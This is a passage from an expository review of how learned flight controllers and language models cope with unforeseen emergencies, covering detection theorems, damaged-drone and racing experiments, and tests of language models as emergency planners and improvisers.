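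*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of Fang and colleagues' earlier paper, proves that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and new cases never overlap. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a case that falls in a gap may be new or may be a familiar kind that the examples missed.

Detecting new kinds of cases is learnable under some conditions. If familiar and new cases never overlap and there are only finitely many possible inputs, a learner can learn to detect new cases when it can choose from almost every possible detector. If the familiar cases can come from only finitely many distributions, learnability depends on whether a single detector can perform close to the best possible level on both the familiar cases and every allowed kind of new case.

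Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) were more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They concluded that detection is learnable if every new case lies at least a fixed distance from all the familiar ones. It is also learnable if new and familiar cases never coincide and the probability of familiar cases changes smoothly from one input to the next. The number of examples needed may depend on the distribution, so designers might not know when they had enough. They can calculate in advance how many examples would be enough if they also know that the familiar cases all lie within a region of limited size.

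By this standard, the imagined jet's failure at 1,500 feet should be easy to detect, since the lowest height in training was 3,000 feet. The bent tail may be impossible to detect from the instruments until somebody moves the controls.

Detecting that a situation is new also differs from knowing how to respond. Fang and colleagues put all new cases in one category, so even a perfect detector would give the same output for an engine failure at low altitude and a bent tail. A warning is most useful when there is a safe fallback, meaning a simpler action that works for almost any fault. Stopping is often a safe fallback for a car, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. On Air France 447, detecting the unreliable speed readings did not save the aircraft.

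A controller can sometimes respond correctly without detecting that conditions are new. The MD-11's engine-control system, for example, corrected flight-path errors without identifying their cause. Good detection is therefore not always necessary for survival, and it is not sufficient either.

### Do the theorems rule machines out?

Machines may be able to handle unfamiliar emergencies even though mathematics offers no guarantee outside the training distribution. When the theoretical upper limit on the error is 100 per cent, the actual error can still be low. Theorems about what is learnable in general have to cover the worst combinations of conditions, but real aircraft obey the same physics before and after a fault, which leaves many regularities that a learner could use.

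The conclusion would also apply to people, because the theorems about changed conditions do not depend on whether the learner is a brain or a computer. Pilots have finite experience too, and cannot distinguish two faults that produce identical evidence. If nobody on board has imagined the cause of an accident, the crew can keep attributing the evidence to the wrong fault. The theorems on imitation apply less directly to pilots, because they also learn from explanations and from the results of their own actions. Machines that use reinforcement learning also learn from the results of their actions.

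People's advantage probably comes from what they know before the emergency. A pilot has spent decades handling objects, driving, reading and talking to others, as well as flying. Flight 232's crew had not practised steering with the engines, but they knew that unequal thrust turns an aircraft. Dodge had never heard of an escape fire, but he knew that fire needs fuel. Both solutions combined familiar knowledge in a new way, so they were closer to past experience than the lack of a procedure suggests.

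Prior experience also affects which explanation a learner tries first. Several explanations can fit the same examples, as they did for Wittgenstein's pupil, so Aaronson and colleagues conclude that success in new conditions depends partly on which explanations a learner favours by default. People's defaults seem to suit the everyday physical world fairly well.

Machines may be able to acquire similar defaults through broad pretraining, which means training on data from many sources before learning a particular task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that this often improves performance in new settings, but stresses that success still requires some relation between the old conditions and the new ones. Pretraining on text might teach a program that an aircraft can land on a river, but only experiments can show whether it also teaches the program how a damaged aircraft will respond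 to a particular throttle movement.

A weaker version of the argument against machines still holds, because every guarantee described here needs an assumption about the emergency, such as a small λ, a known distance or a fault with a non-zero prior. If nobody can check that assumption beforehand, the theorem cannot justify trusting a machine with the emergency, and estimating how often new kinds of emergency occur is itself difficult. The same theorems cannot justify trusting a crew either, so the choice between machine and crew has to rest on other evidence.

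The theorems are also of little help when the goal changes, because each assumes that the measure of error or loss has already been chosen. A theorem could put an upper limit on how often a controller fails to choose the best available landing place, but only after somebody had defined what makes one landing place better than another.

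## Experiments with learned controllers on damaged and racing aircraft

Engineers test learned controllers because they cannot work out by mathematics alone how well a particular controller will fly a damaged aircraft. They have done this mainly in simulation and on small drones, where a crash hurts nobody. In these tests, they weakened motors, jammed control surfaces and raced drones against champion pilots.

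### Domain randomization

A controller that trains in a single simulation learns to fly one imaginary aircraft. A real aircraft always differs from it a little, and a damaged one may differ a lot. With domain randomization, the simulator therefore draws properties such as weight, drag and motor strength afresh for each practice flight, from ranges that the designers have chosen. If ξ stands for the properties drawn and *J*(π, ξ) for the expected total reward of policy π on that aircraft, training looks for the policy with the highest average

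E[*J*(π, ξ)]

over all the aircraft in the range. In the simplest version the controller has no memory and no information about which aircraft it is flying, so it needs one way of flying that suits them all.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose an aircraft has rolled *e* degrees away from level, and the controller responds with a correction of *k* × *e*. The number *k* is called the gain. If *s* is the strength of the controls, the error after one step is

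*e*′ = (1 − *sk*)*e*.

On a normal aircraft *s* is 1, and a gain of 1 removes the whole error at once. If *s* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, a gain of 1 still works, leaving at most half the error after each step. But if *s* is 2.5, the same gain turns an error of 10 degrees into 15 degrees the other way, and then into 22.5. Lowering the gain to ⅔ keeps the aircraft stable for any *s* from 0.5 to 2.5. But correction is slower, with a third of the error now remaining after each step on a normal aircraft and up to two thirds on the others.

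In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in general terms. A policy without memory can become overcautious because it has to perform across the whole range.

A racing team from Delft University of Technology found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes six controllers that the team trained for a drone competition in Abu Dhabi. The most reliable one was trained with nearly all the drone's properties varying by 50 per cent. It took about 23 seconds to fly two laps and completed 88.4 per cent of its 43 flights. The fastest took about 16 seconds and was trained with narrower ranges for several properties, some as small as 15 per cent. The team also changed the rewards between controllers, so the ranges alone do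 not explain the difference.

On the fastest lap, the forces on the drone sometimes differed from the standard model's predictions by more than 30 per cent, but the drone still finished the lap. Varied practice seems to help machines much as it helped Landman's pilots.

### Online adaptation

A controller with a memory can avoid much of this compromise. In the example above, a gain of 1 turned an error of 10 degrees into 15 degrees the other way. The aircraft moved 25 degrees when the controller commanded 10, so *s* is 2.5, and a gain of 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 will remove the remaining error in the next step. Real sensors are noisy and gusts also move the aircraft, so the controller needs a longer record of commands and responses, from which it estimates *s* by inferring the hidden fault.

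One approach keeps the controller's network fixed during flight. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-rotor drone in two phases, using a method other researchers had developed for a walking robot. In the first phase, the simulator supplied the drone's true physical properties, and a small network called an encoder compressed them into eight numbers. The policy learned to fly using those numbers and the usual measurements.

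A real drone's properties are not directly available to the encoder. In the second phase, the researchers froze the encoder and the policy and trained another network to estimate the same eight numbers from the last second of movements and commands. This network replaces the encoder in flight. If a motor weakens, the drone responds differently, the eight numbers change, and the policy changes its commands.

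Designers can also let the controller itself keep learning in the air. This allows larger changes in behaviour, but nobody can test the resulting controller before take-off.

### Adaptive aircraft since the X-15

Engineers tried online adaptation long before they had useful neural networks. One of NASA's X-15 rocket aircraft had a control system that continually adjusted its own gain. On 15 November 1967, during a flight to 266,000 feet, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but was then diving into thicker air.

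Control surfaces become more powerful as the air thickens, so the adaptive system, whose purpose was to adjust the gain, needed to lower it. Instead, in conditions far from those of a normal descent, an oscillation in the system kept the gain high. The nose pitched up and down with growing force until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams. Investigators thought that he had also misread an instrument and might have had vertigo, so the adaptive system was only part of the cause.

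In the 2000s NASA fitted a modified F-15 with a neural network that changed during flight. The network compared the response the pilot had asked for with the one the aircraft gave, and added commands to close the gap. Engineers imitated damage by locking one half of the horizontal tail in place. They reported in 2007 that with the network switched on, the nose generally responded better, but roll was harder to control and the pilots tended to set off oscillations in it.

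A decade later, NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tried to control aircraft without a model built in advance. In tests on small unpowered aircraft, its software moved the control surfaces in small, carefully designed patterns during flight, measured the response and used it to build a model of the aircraft and adjust the controls. Such a system treats almost every aircraft as new, including a damaged one, so the approach is promising for something like the imagined jet's bent tail. But it needs enough height to experiment safely and control surfaces that still affect the aircraft's motion.

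In 2024, researchers from Delft and the German Aerospace Center reported flight tests of a reinforcement learning controller on a larger aircraft, a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller kept learning in flight. Methods of this kind estimate how the aircraft is currently responding and use that estimate to update the policy. Raguse and colleagues point out that the adaptation is only as good as the estimate. The tests show that such a controller can run on a passenger-sized aircraft, but they are not evidence that it could save a seriously damaged one.

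The degrees of novelty are harder to apply to these systems, because a controller that learns during flight has no fixed training distribution. Its ability to adapt depends on whether its model can represent the fault. In the small calculation, a controller that estimates *s* can detect that the controls have become weaker or stronger. If its designers allowed *s* to be negative, it can also detect that they have reversed. But it cannot represent the bent tail, because the calculation has no number for the nose.

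### New values of known faults

Learned controllers have mostly succeeded on kinds of fault their designers anticipated, but with a different severity or timing. Kim and colleagues tested their drone with one motor turning 10 to 20 per cent too slowly. Because thrust grows with the square of motor speed, a 20 per cent slowdown cuts the motor's thrust by 36 per cent. With the learned controller, the drone stayed within about 17 centimetres of its target for at least a second in 95 of 100 simulated trials, compared with 53 for an ordinary fixed controller.

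The controller also succeeded in 91 and 96 per cent of trials on two drones not used in training. One was 50 per cent heavier than the training drone, although training had varied its physical properties by only 20 per cent.

It is less clear how much of this came from recognising the fault. An older type of estimating network succeeded in 86 per cent of trials, even though its errors in estimating the eight numbers were about 50 times larger, so hovering with a weak motor evidently does not require a very accurate diagnosis. The learned policy also had a limited role, because it could change the ordinary controller's commands by no more than 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues left out complete motor failure.

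There is also some evidence from real flights. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone controller that turns simplified camera images directly into motor commands and estimates the drone's properties as it flies. When the battery ran down and the motors could no longer reach their top speed, the controller accurately estimated the new limit and adjusted its path. A draining battery is a mild, gradual problem, but the controller adapted to it while flying at racing speed.

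Jammed control surfaces are a harder test. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood gave every controller a description of the fault, stating which surface had failed and its current angle. They wanted to know how a network should use this information. One network simply received the description as six extra inputs. In the other designs, a second network read the description and adjusted the inside of the first. In the version called FiLM, each hidden layer computes

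*h*′ = tanh(*a* ⊙ (*Wh* + *b*) + *c*),

where *h* is the layer's input, *W* and *b* are numbers fixed in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The second network supplies *a* and *c*, so news of a jammed rudder can strengthen some internal signals and weaken others. A version called LoRA changes *W* instead.

In training, a failed control surface stayed stuck at one angle. The researchers then ran two kinds of test, each with 1,000 simulated flights. In one, the surface again stuck at one angle, sometimes between those used in training. In the other, it fluttered, jumping to a new angle every 0.2 to 1 second for up to ten seconds. The table shows how far the aircraft strayed from its path when the rudder failed.

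| Controller | Stuck rudder: average largest error (m) | Stuck rudder: worst flight (m) | Fluttering rudder: average largest error (m) | Fluttering rudder: worst flight (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 | 36.8 | 79.4 | 159.9 |
| FiLM | 9.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
| LoRA | 9.7 | 21.6 | 20.1 | 29.9 |

All three coped with the stuck rudder. During flutter, controllers that had looked fairly similar performed very differently, like the two in the imagined jet. Small design choices also mattered. LoRA has a setting that determines how much the second network can change. Settings of 32 and 64 worked well, but at 48 the aircraft strayed by more than 150 metres during flutter.

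Marquis and Farhood describe flutter as fundamentally different from the failures in training. But it is closer to a known fault with new timing than to a new kind of fault, because the controller was always given the rudder's angle, and most of those angles were within the trained range. The crew of Flight 232 had no such information and had to find out for themselves what their aircraft could still do. Marquis and Farhood suggest that another program could estimate the fault from the aircraft's behaviour, but they did not test one.

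### Unfamiliar surroundings

An undamaged aircraft can also fail in an unfamiliar place. *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated drone in caves, using 100 pairs of start and end points in each. The learned part of the drone's controller proposes many sequences of commands. The controller then simulates each sequence and blends them, giving more weight to those with good results. The researchers compared this controller with an unlearned version, which draws its proposals from a simple bell curve, and with a slow safety controller that plans a collision-free route through a map.

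The learned controller reached the goal on every flight in the small space where it had trained, which contained one large block, but on only 71 per cent of flights in a space full of pillars. The safety controller's success rate fell from 100 to 94 per cent. In the larger caves, which came from scans of a real underground course, the learned controller's success rate fell to 76 per cent in an unfamiliar chamber. Ward and colleagues give its rate in the training tunnels as 93 per cent in their text and 88 per cent in their table.

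| Controller | New small space: success | New small space: average time (s) | New large cave: success | New large cave: average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | 94% | 60 | 86% | 133 |
| Unlearned proposals | 93% | 37 | 78% | 41 |
| Learned proposals | 71% | 28 | 76% | 38 |
| Switching between learned and safety controllers | 92% | 51 | 84% | 51 |

Among the pillars, the unlearned version did far better than the learned one, so training probably caused the learned version's poor results there. In the large chamber, the unlearned version did almost as badly as the learned one, down from 90 per cent in the tunnels, so the chamber may have been a harder place to fly.

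The last row of the table shows the arrangement that Ward and colleagues propose. A detector estimates how unfamiliar the surroundings are and hands over to the safety controller when they seem too unfamiliar, an idea related to runtime assurance. In the large chamber, this was almost as safe as using the safety controller alone and more than twice as fast. It depended on having a fallback that works in strange caves and a drone that did not need to hurry. Only the surroundings had changed, not the drone, so this test is closest to the mildest degree of novelty.

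### New kinds of fault

The best-known success with unforeseen damage involved robots on the ground. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues published a method that let a six-legged robot learn to walk again after they had broken or removed parts of its legs. Before the damage, they had used a simulation of the intact robot to find about 13,000 ways of walking and predict the speed of each. The damaged robot tried a promising gait and measured its actual speed. It then adjusted its predictions for similar gaits and tried the next most promising one. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes.

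The simulation contained no damaged robots, so this was a new kind of fault. The robot needed a wide choice of behaviours and a quick way to measure success, but it did not need to identify the damage. Orasanu and Connolly's advice about acting in small steps applies, since every failed attempt improved the next one. A robot that falls over can get up and try another gait, but an aircraft can learn this way only from trials that leave it flying.

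The Delft racing team came across two faults it had not planned for. Hard turns and vibration pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit of 16 *g* (16 times the acceleration due to gravity). The sensor then gave badly wrong readings, and the drone lost track of its position. It crashed several times, even though the network steering it responded correctly to the false information it received.

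The engineers worked out the cause and added a rule to the software. If a reading differs too much from what a model of the drone predicts, the software uses the prediction instead. The controller that later won the competition's time trial completed two of four flights before this change and all three afterwards. Seven flights is a small sample. The diagnosis came entirely from people, who used the recordings to make it between flights.

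The drone dealt with the other fault largely by itself. Its camera cables bent under acceleration and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. The software already discarded gate detections that did not fit the drone's expected position, which also removed most of the false information from corrupted images. The drone completed two laps with half of its images damaged. Like the MD-11's engine-control system, it corrected its course without identifying the fault. Two of the ten flights still ended in crashes, one with 75 per cent of the images corrupted and one when the camera failed completely.

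Each of the controllers built by Bahnam and colleagues succeeded in about 90 per cent of its simulated flights, but the team found that simulated crash rates predicted real ones poorly because the simulator did not reproduce errors in the drone's vision. NASA had a similar problem with its F-15 simulator when it tried to steer the aircraft with its engines.

### Racing against people

Drone races offer the most direct comparison between machines and people. The human pilots stand on the ground and steer while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. They must decide within fractions of a second, although nobody's life depends on their decisions.

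Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first machine to beat champion drone racers. Kaufmann and colleagues described it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Its policy learned in simulation, with adjustments based on recordings of real flights. In 2022 it won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four came after hitting the opponent's drone, four after hitting a gate, and only two from being slower.

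Swift's designers had prepared it using a motion-tracking system around the arena, which the Abu Dhabi competition of April 2025 did not allow. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and had to complete two laps through 11 gates. According to Bahnam and colleagues, the Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout contest. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the published results was 19.14 seconds.

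The knockout results are less informative than the lap times. None of the three champions recorded a finishing time against the Delft drone, and in the final the drone did not record one either. Two other AI teams failed to record a time in the quarter-finals and lost to human pilots who finished in more than 23 seconds. The winning drone was clearly faster than the human pilots, but the contest as a whole does not suggest that learned controllers were generally more reliable.

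The flying also involved little novelty. The Delft drone had a map of the gates, and its controller had practised for the track in simulation. Guido de Croon, one of its developers, says in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the training took something like "millions of tries". The results show that a learned controller can fly faster than champions when its designers know the task. Verraest and colleagues, who include members of the same team, write that such racing systems cannot generalise beyond the structured settings they were designed for, whereas people can fly unfamiliar tracks and different drones with little practice.

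### Collisions and recovery

Other drones make a race less predictable. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes races against MinChan Kim, a world champion, in a hangar without motion tracking. The autonomous drone used learned vision, but it steered without a learned controller, repeatedly solving an optimisation problem to follow a precomputed route. The races are therefore better evidence about autonomous racing in general than about learned steering.

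Kim averaged 5.80 seconds a lap, slightly faster than the machine's 6.02, but the machine's lap times varied only about a seventh as much as his. The machine crashed four times in 45 laps, and Kim crashed twice in 63. Three of the machine's crashes were collisions with Kim's drone, and in two of those Kim recovered and flew on. Its other crash did not involve Kim's drone, so with one such crash in 45 laps, its reliability on an empty track was at least comparable to his.

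Bosello and colleagues contrast the machine's consistency, "even to a fault", with Kim's greater adaptability. The machine's vision system detected only gates. The Delft drone had the same limitation, and in a race between four machines it flew into another team's drone and finished third.

Kim and the institute's team met again in January 2026, in the final of the competition's second season. According to the organisers' account in ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), the team's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, but Kim won a best-of-nine contest. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that each side had won four races when the autonomous drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. Kim said afterwards that he had been too nervous to breathe.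 He had kept far enough behind the other drone to avoid its disturbed air.

Aisha AlShehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that Kim's advantage was that he could fall and keep flying, which her team's drone could not do after a crash. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb the sensors enough to make the machine lose control. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues had similarly said that they had not trained Swift to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works.

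A collision is a new kind of fault for these machines. The drone may be tumbling, a propeller may have chipped, and the software may have lost track of the drone's position. Human pilots have usually crashed hundreds of times, so part of their advantage in these races comes from more relevant practice. Designers could add tumbling starts and chipped propellers to the simulator, and a controller might then learn to recover. But they would have to think of each addition before the race, which they did not do with the accelerometer.

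There are also very few collisions to judge from. Kim's two recoveries and a single deciding race are consistent with what the engineers believe about their machines, but they cannot show how large the difference is.

### Goals fixed before take-off

In all these experiments, people chose the goal in advance and the controller kept it. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (Habib, Maqsood and ud Din, 2025) comes closest to a change of goal. A four-rotor drone that loses one propeller can no longer hold its position and heading in the normal way. The paper's simulated controller instead keeps the drone at the height where the propeller failed for as long as possible, so that someone has a chance to save the drone and its load.

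Giving up position to stay in the air is sensible, and a pilot might do the same, but Habib and colleagues made that choice for the controller when they wrote a reward that scores only height and rates of rotation. They also trained the controller for exactly this failure.

The Delft drone shows what can happen when a controller has been given no alternative goal. On the flight with 75 per cent of its images corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, passed through one gate and crashed into the next. Carrying on was reasonable in a race, where the worst outcome was a broken drone. With passengers on board, the controller would have needed to evaluate slowing down or landing, but its reward included neither.

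## Experiments with language models as emergency planners

Language models train on text that describes aircraft landing in fields, on roads and on rivers, often with the reasons for choosing the site. It also covers burning buildings, chemical spills, crowds and other things that no flight or driving simulator contains. Researchers therefore hope that these models can help with new kinds of fault and changes of goal, where controllers trained for a single task have had the least success. Many of the experiments use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

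A delivery drone's ordinary controller tracks its position, its speed and nearby obstacles, and these measurements may not distinguish a burning roof from a safe landing place. A model trained on general text can connect fire with danger even if the drone's own training included no fires.

### A fast detector and a slow planner

Language models can take many seconds to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system for drones around this weakness. A vision program first turns the camera image into a short description of the objects in view. A small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. The system then compares this embedding, *e*, with the embeddings *e*ᵢ that it stored during earlier, uneventful flights. The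 simplest version of its anomaly score is

*s* = −max [(*e* · *e*ᵢ) ÷ (|*e*| |*e*ᵢ|)],

where the maximum runs over all the stored embeddings. The score is lowest, at −1, when the drone has met an almost identical scene before. In the experiments, a score higher than 95 per cent of the ordinary ones raised an alarm. The whole check takes about a twentieth of a second on a computer small enough for a drone.

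This threshold guarantees some false alarms, so a larger language model checks each alarm. It reads the description and either lets the drone carry on or picks a fallback from a list, such as a car park or an open field. In one test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the model chose the alternative spot, and when both spots were occupied, it had the drone hover.

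Meanwhile, the motion planner keeps the fallbacks open. It computes a complete route to each one and requires all the routes to begin in the same way. If the answer may take up to *K* time steps, the commands *u* for any two fallback routes *i* and *j* must satisfy

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *u*ⱼ(*t*) for *t* = 0, 1, …, *K*.

The drone flies this shared beginning while it waits for the answer, and can then turn onto any of the routes. It generally slows down to make this possible. Sinha and colleagues proved that at least one fallback always remains within reach if one exists at the start and the drone moves as its model predicts. The drone will also reach the fallback the language model picks, if the answer comes in time.

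One study compared three planners in 500 simulated scenarios. The first looked for an escape route only after detecting the danger, and it reached the chosen fallback in 15 per cent of cases. The second kept escape routes ready but ignored the time the language model needed, and it succeeded in 23 per cent. The full design, which kept escape routes ready and allowed for that time, succeeded in every case.

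That perfect score means only that the drone reached the place the language model picked, which could still be a bad choice. In a separate written test about an air taxi, GPT-4 correctly judged whether an anomaly called for a fallback in 90 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, which took longer, and in 79 per cent when it answered immediately.

### The cost of delay

A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres during a two-second wait for a language model's answer. The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 metres a second and the model had 1.5 seconds to respond, so the drone covered less than 4 metres in that time.

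When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step over a network, it took 18.9 seconds on average. In that time, an aircraft travels 567 metres at 30 metres a second, or about 1.8 kilometres at Flight 1549's 190 knots. The delay would also have used up two thirds of the 28 seconds in which the Rensselaer planner could still find a runway for that flight. The smaller GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds.

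Unlike a drone, a gliding airliner also cannot slow down or hover to gain time, and it will lose some of its options during any delay, whatever route it flies.

The same group later designed a system that does most of its slow reasoning before an emergency. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model regularly searches the drone's view for places that match a written description, such as "empty flat roofs". Each search takes about 6 seconds. Another model spends 4 to 16 seconds listing possible dangers in the surroundings, such as high temperatures or people nearby. The drone stores both results. In an emergency, it only has to check the current surroundings against the stored dangers, which takes about a hundredth of a second, and plan a route, which takes 1.3 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres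 a second would travel about 39 metres while planning the route. Pilots of single-engine aircraft similarly learn to look out for suitable landing fields as they fly.

The stored list also helped a walking robot in a room under construction, where the robot could treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as a hazard. With the best embedding model, the system scored 90 per cent, the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and its accuracy on dangerous ones. The best of three language models questioned on the spot scored 87 per cent. But with two other embedding models the system scored only 73 and 66 per cent, so its advantage depends on choosing the right embedding model beforehand.

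### Goals chosen from a list

Engineers wrote the list of fallbacks for both systems. Both are still more flexible than the Rensselaer planner, which was limited to runways, because engineers can add "a long, straight stretch of water" with one line of text. Ganai and colleagues left the automatic extraction of such descriptions to later work.

A vision-language model can also distinguish between landing sites that look equally good to other sensors. For example, a town square may be flat and open but full of people on market day. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first uses a simple program to find candidate landing areas in aerial images. A larger model then combines the images with map data to look for crowds and temporary structures. The system identified risks much more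 accurately than methods based only on the shape of the ground.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses a vision-language model as an emergency planner for ships. When something unusual appears, the model chooses a short manoeuvre from a pre-approved list, or holds the ship in position, until a person takes over with a joystick. The researchers compared its choices with those of human judges and tried the system in a harbour. The model needs to act sensibly only for a short time, and a ship can usually stay where it is safely.

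All these planners assume that the machine still works normally. Ganai and colleagues explicitly leave the problem of already failing robots to future research. Their system could therefore give up on a landing place but could not work out how to steer with a bent tail. The learned controllers that kept damaged aircraft on course had no way to change the goal. An aircraft with a bent tail and no runway within reach would need both abilities.

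### Improvising with everyday objects

Choosing from a list is also easier than inventing an option. To test invention, researchers have borrowed a type of puzzle from psychology in which people must use a familiar object in an unfamiliar way. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,683 such problems and is named after the television hero who escapes danger with whatever is lying around. One solution uses a wine bottle as a rolling pin. About a fifth of the problems have no solution, and for those the correct answer is to explain why.

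In one experiment, 252 people in Britain and seven language models worked on a sample of 323 problems, and other people graded the answers. A randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1 per cent of the time. Most of the models were correct 35 to 42 per cent of the time, and even the best, GPT-4 and Claude 2, did worse than people. Many of the models' wrong answers were physically impossible, such as GPT-4's suggestion to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks.

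The gap was narrower when Tian and colleagues collected several answers to each problem and judged by the majority. People solved 79.3 per cent of the problems and GPT-4 solved 73.3 per cent. GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a workable solution, but people stayed ahead because it rarely recognised when a problem had none. Changing a goal begins with recognising that the original one cannot be met, as when a pilot accepts that no runway is within reach.

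These models are now old, and newer tests use different puzzles. In *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a model reads about the household objects in a scene and must choose the right object and the right part of it, such as the tip of a key for cutting open a box. Across about 14,000 tasks, GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52 per cent of the time, but the right object and part only 18 per cent. The best of the ten models, the much smaller Qwen3-32B, chose both correctly 26 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.2 did find the right part, it explained much better how to use it.

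The low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 itself generated the tasks, and each has only one accepted answer, so a model that finds another workable tool gets no credit. Language models checked for better answers but could have missed some. Qian and colleagues report no human scores for these tasks, so the 18 per cent cannot be compared with the 65.1 per cent that people achieved on MacGyver.

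In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) then replaced the written descriptions with pictures that a model could inspect one at a time. GPT-5.4 found the right object and part in 19 per cent of 333 tasks, inspecting fewer than two objects per task on average. A small Qwen model inspected about five per task but got the same score, so looking at more objects was not enough. The best untrained model reached 24 per cent.

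Training made a larger difference, raising an even smaller Qwen model's score from 16 to 42 per cent. The model trained on 868 other tasks, first learning to imitate careful inspections and then to prefer sound reasoning to plausible mistakes. The test used different scenes and objects, so models can get better at this kind of improvisation with training. But part of the gain may come from learning what the puzzle-setters regard as the best answer, because the same process produced the training and test tasks.

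### Trying out a tool before using it

Written puzzles don't require anyone to carry out the plan. Someone who picks up a crowbar to reach a distant object feels at once that it is too heavy, but someone planning on paper gets no such warning. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) measured how much physical testing adds. A robot arm that had learned to pull a puck with a toy hockey stick had to find a substitute among objects such as canes, crowbars and a selfie stick. The arm also had to find a substitute for a wooden spoon used to scoop sweets, and a four-legged robot had to find something to stand on to reach a high shelf.

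The system first asks GPT-5.2 which features of the original tool might matter, such as its length, weight or the angle of its tip. It then makes altered copies of the tool in a simulator, tries the task with each and records which changes cause failure. Finally, it looks for real objects whose important features fall within the range that worked. The table shows the average share of the suitable tools that each method ranked among its top choices.

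| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 choosing from a photograph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with 3D models of the objects | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2's suggested features, tested in simulation | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Every available object tested in simulation | 100% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 suggested useful features but chose tools badly, even when it had accurate data on their shapes. Some simpler vision programs did better, finding half of the suitable tools for pulling. Simulation supplied information GPT-5.2 lacked, including how much weight the robot's arm could hold. The fire commanders Klein studied did a similar simulation in their heads when they imagined an action before taking it.

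Their imagination worked in seconds. Once the simulations were finished, the robot's software still needed about 12 seconds to assess each object for pulling or scooping and about two minutes for each possible platform, though Akbulut and colleagues had not tried to make it fast. In *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model designs new tools, which a program then refines through repeated trials in simulation. This method suits a robot that can wait, but pilots whose engines have failed have no time to test dozens of designs.

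### Language models in the cockpit

The cockpit tests by Yuan and colleagues, in which the best model completed 72.6 per cent of runs, come closer to a real emergency because operating a switch has consequences. Each model attempted every task three times, and the best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded all three times on 53.4 per cent of tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, that figure would have been about 38 per cent (0.726³), so some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. But across all the models, 31 per cent of model and task combinations had both successes and failures. When they forgot a step in one attempt, most of the models usually carried it out in at least one of their other attempts at the same task.

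Other mistakes came from reasoning that sounded sensible in general but conflicted with the requirements of the particular aircraft. While restoring power after an electrical fire, one model left the standby battery off, treating this as part of the fire procedure, although the aircraft's handbook required otherwise. Another model dismissed an active fire warning as left over from a fire that had gone out, and ended the task. In the four types of emergency where several models made the same reasoned mistakes, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent on a set of comparison tasks.

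The cockpit instruments also change only when the model moves a control, so a fire does not spread while the model reasons. GPT-5.6-sol needed about 13 rounds of reasoning per task. At three seconds a round, that would take about 40 seconds, as long as Flight 1549's crew had been without engines when the first officer began the checklist. The scoring treats some errors as irreversible, so correcting a dangerous setting later does not cancel the violation. But the model receives no warning that it has made such an error, and the error does not make the aircraft lose height.

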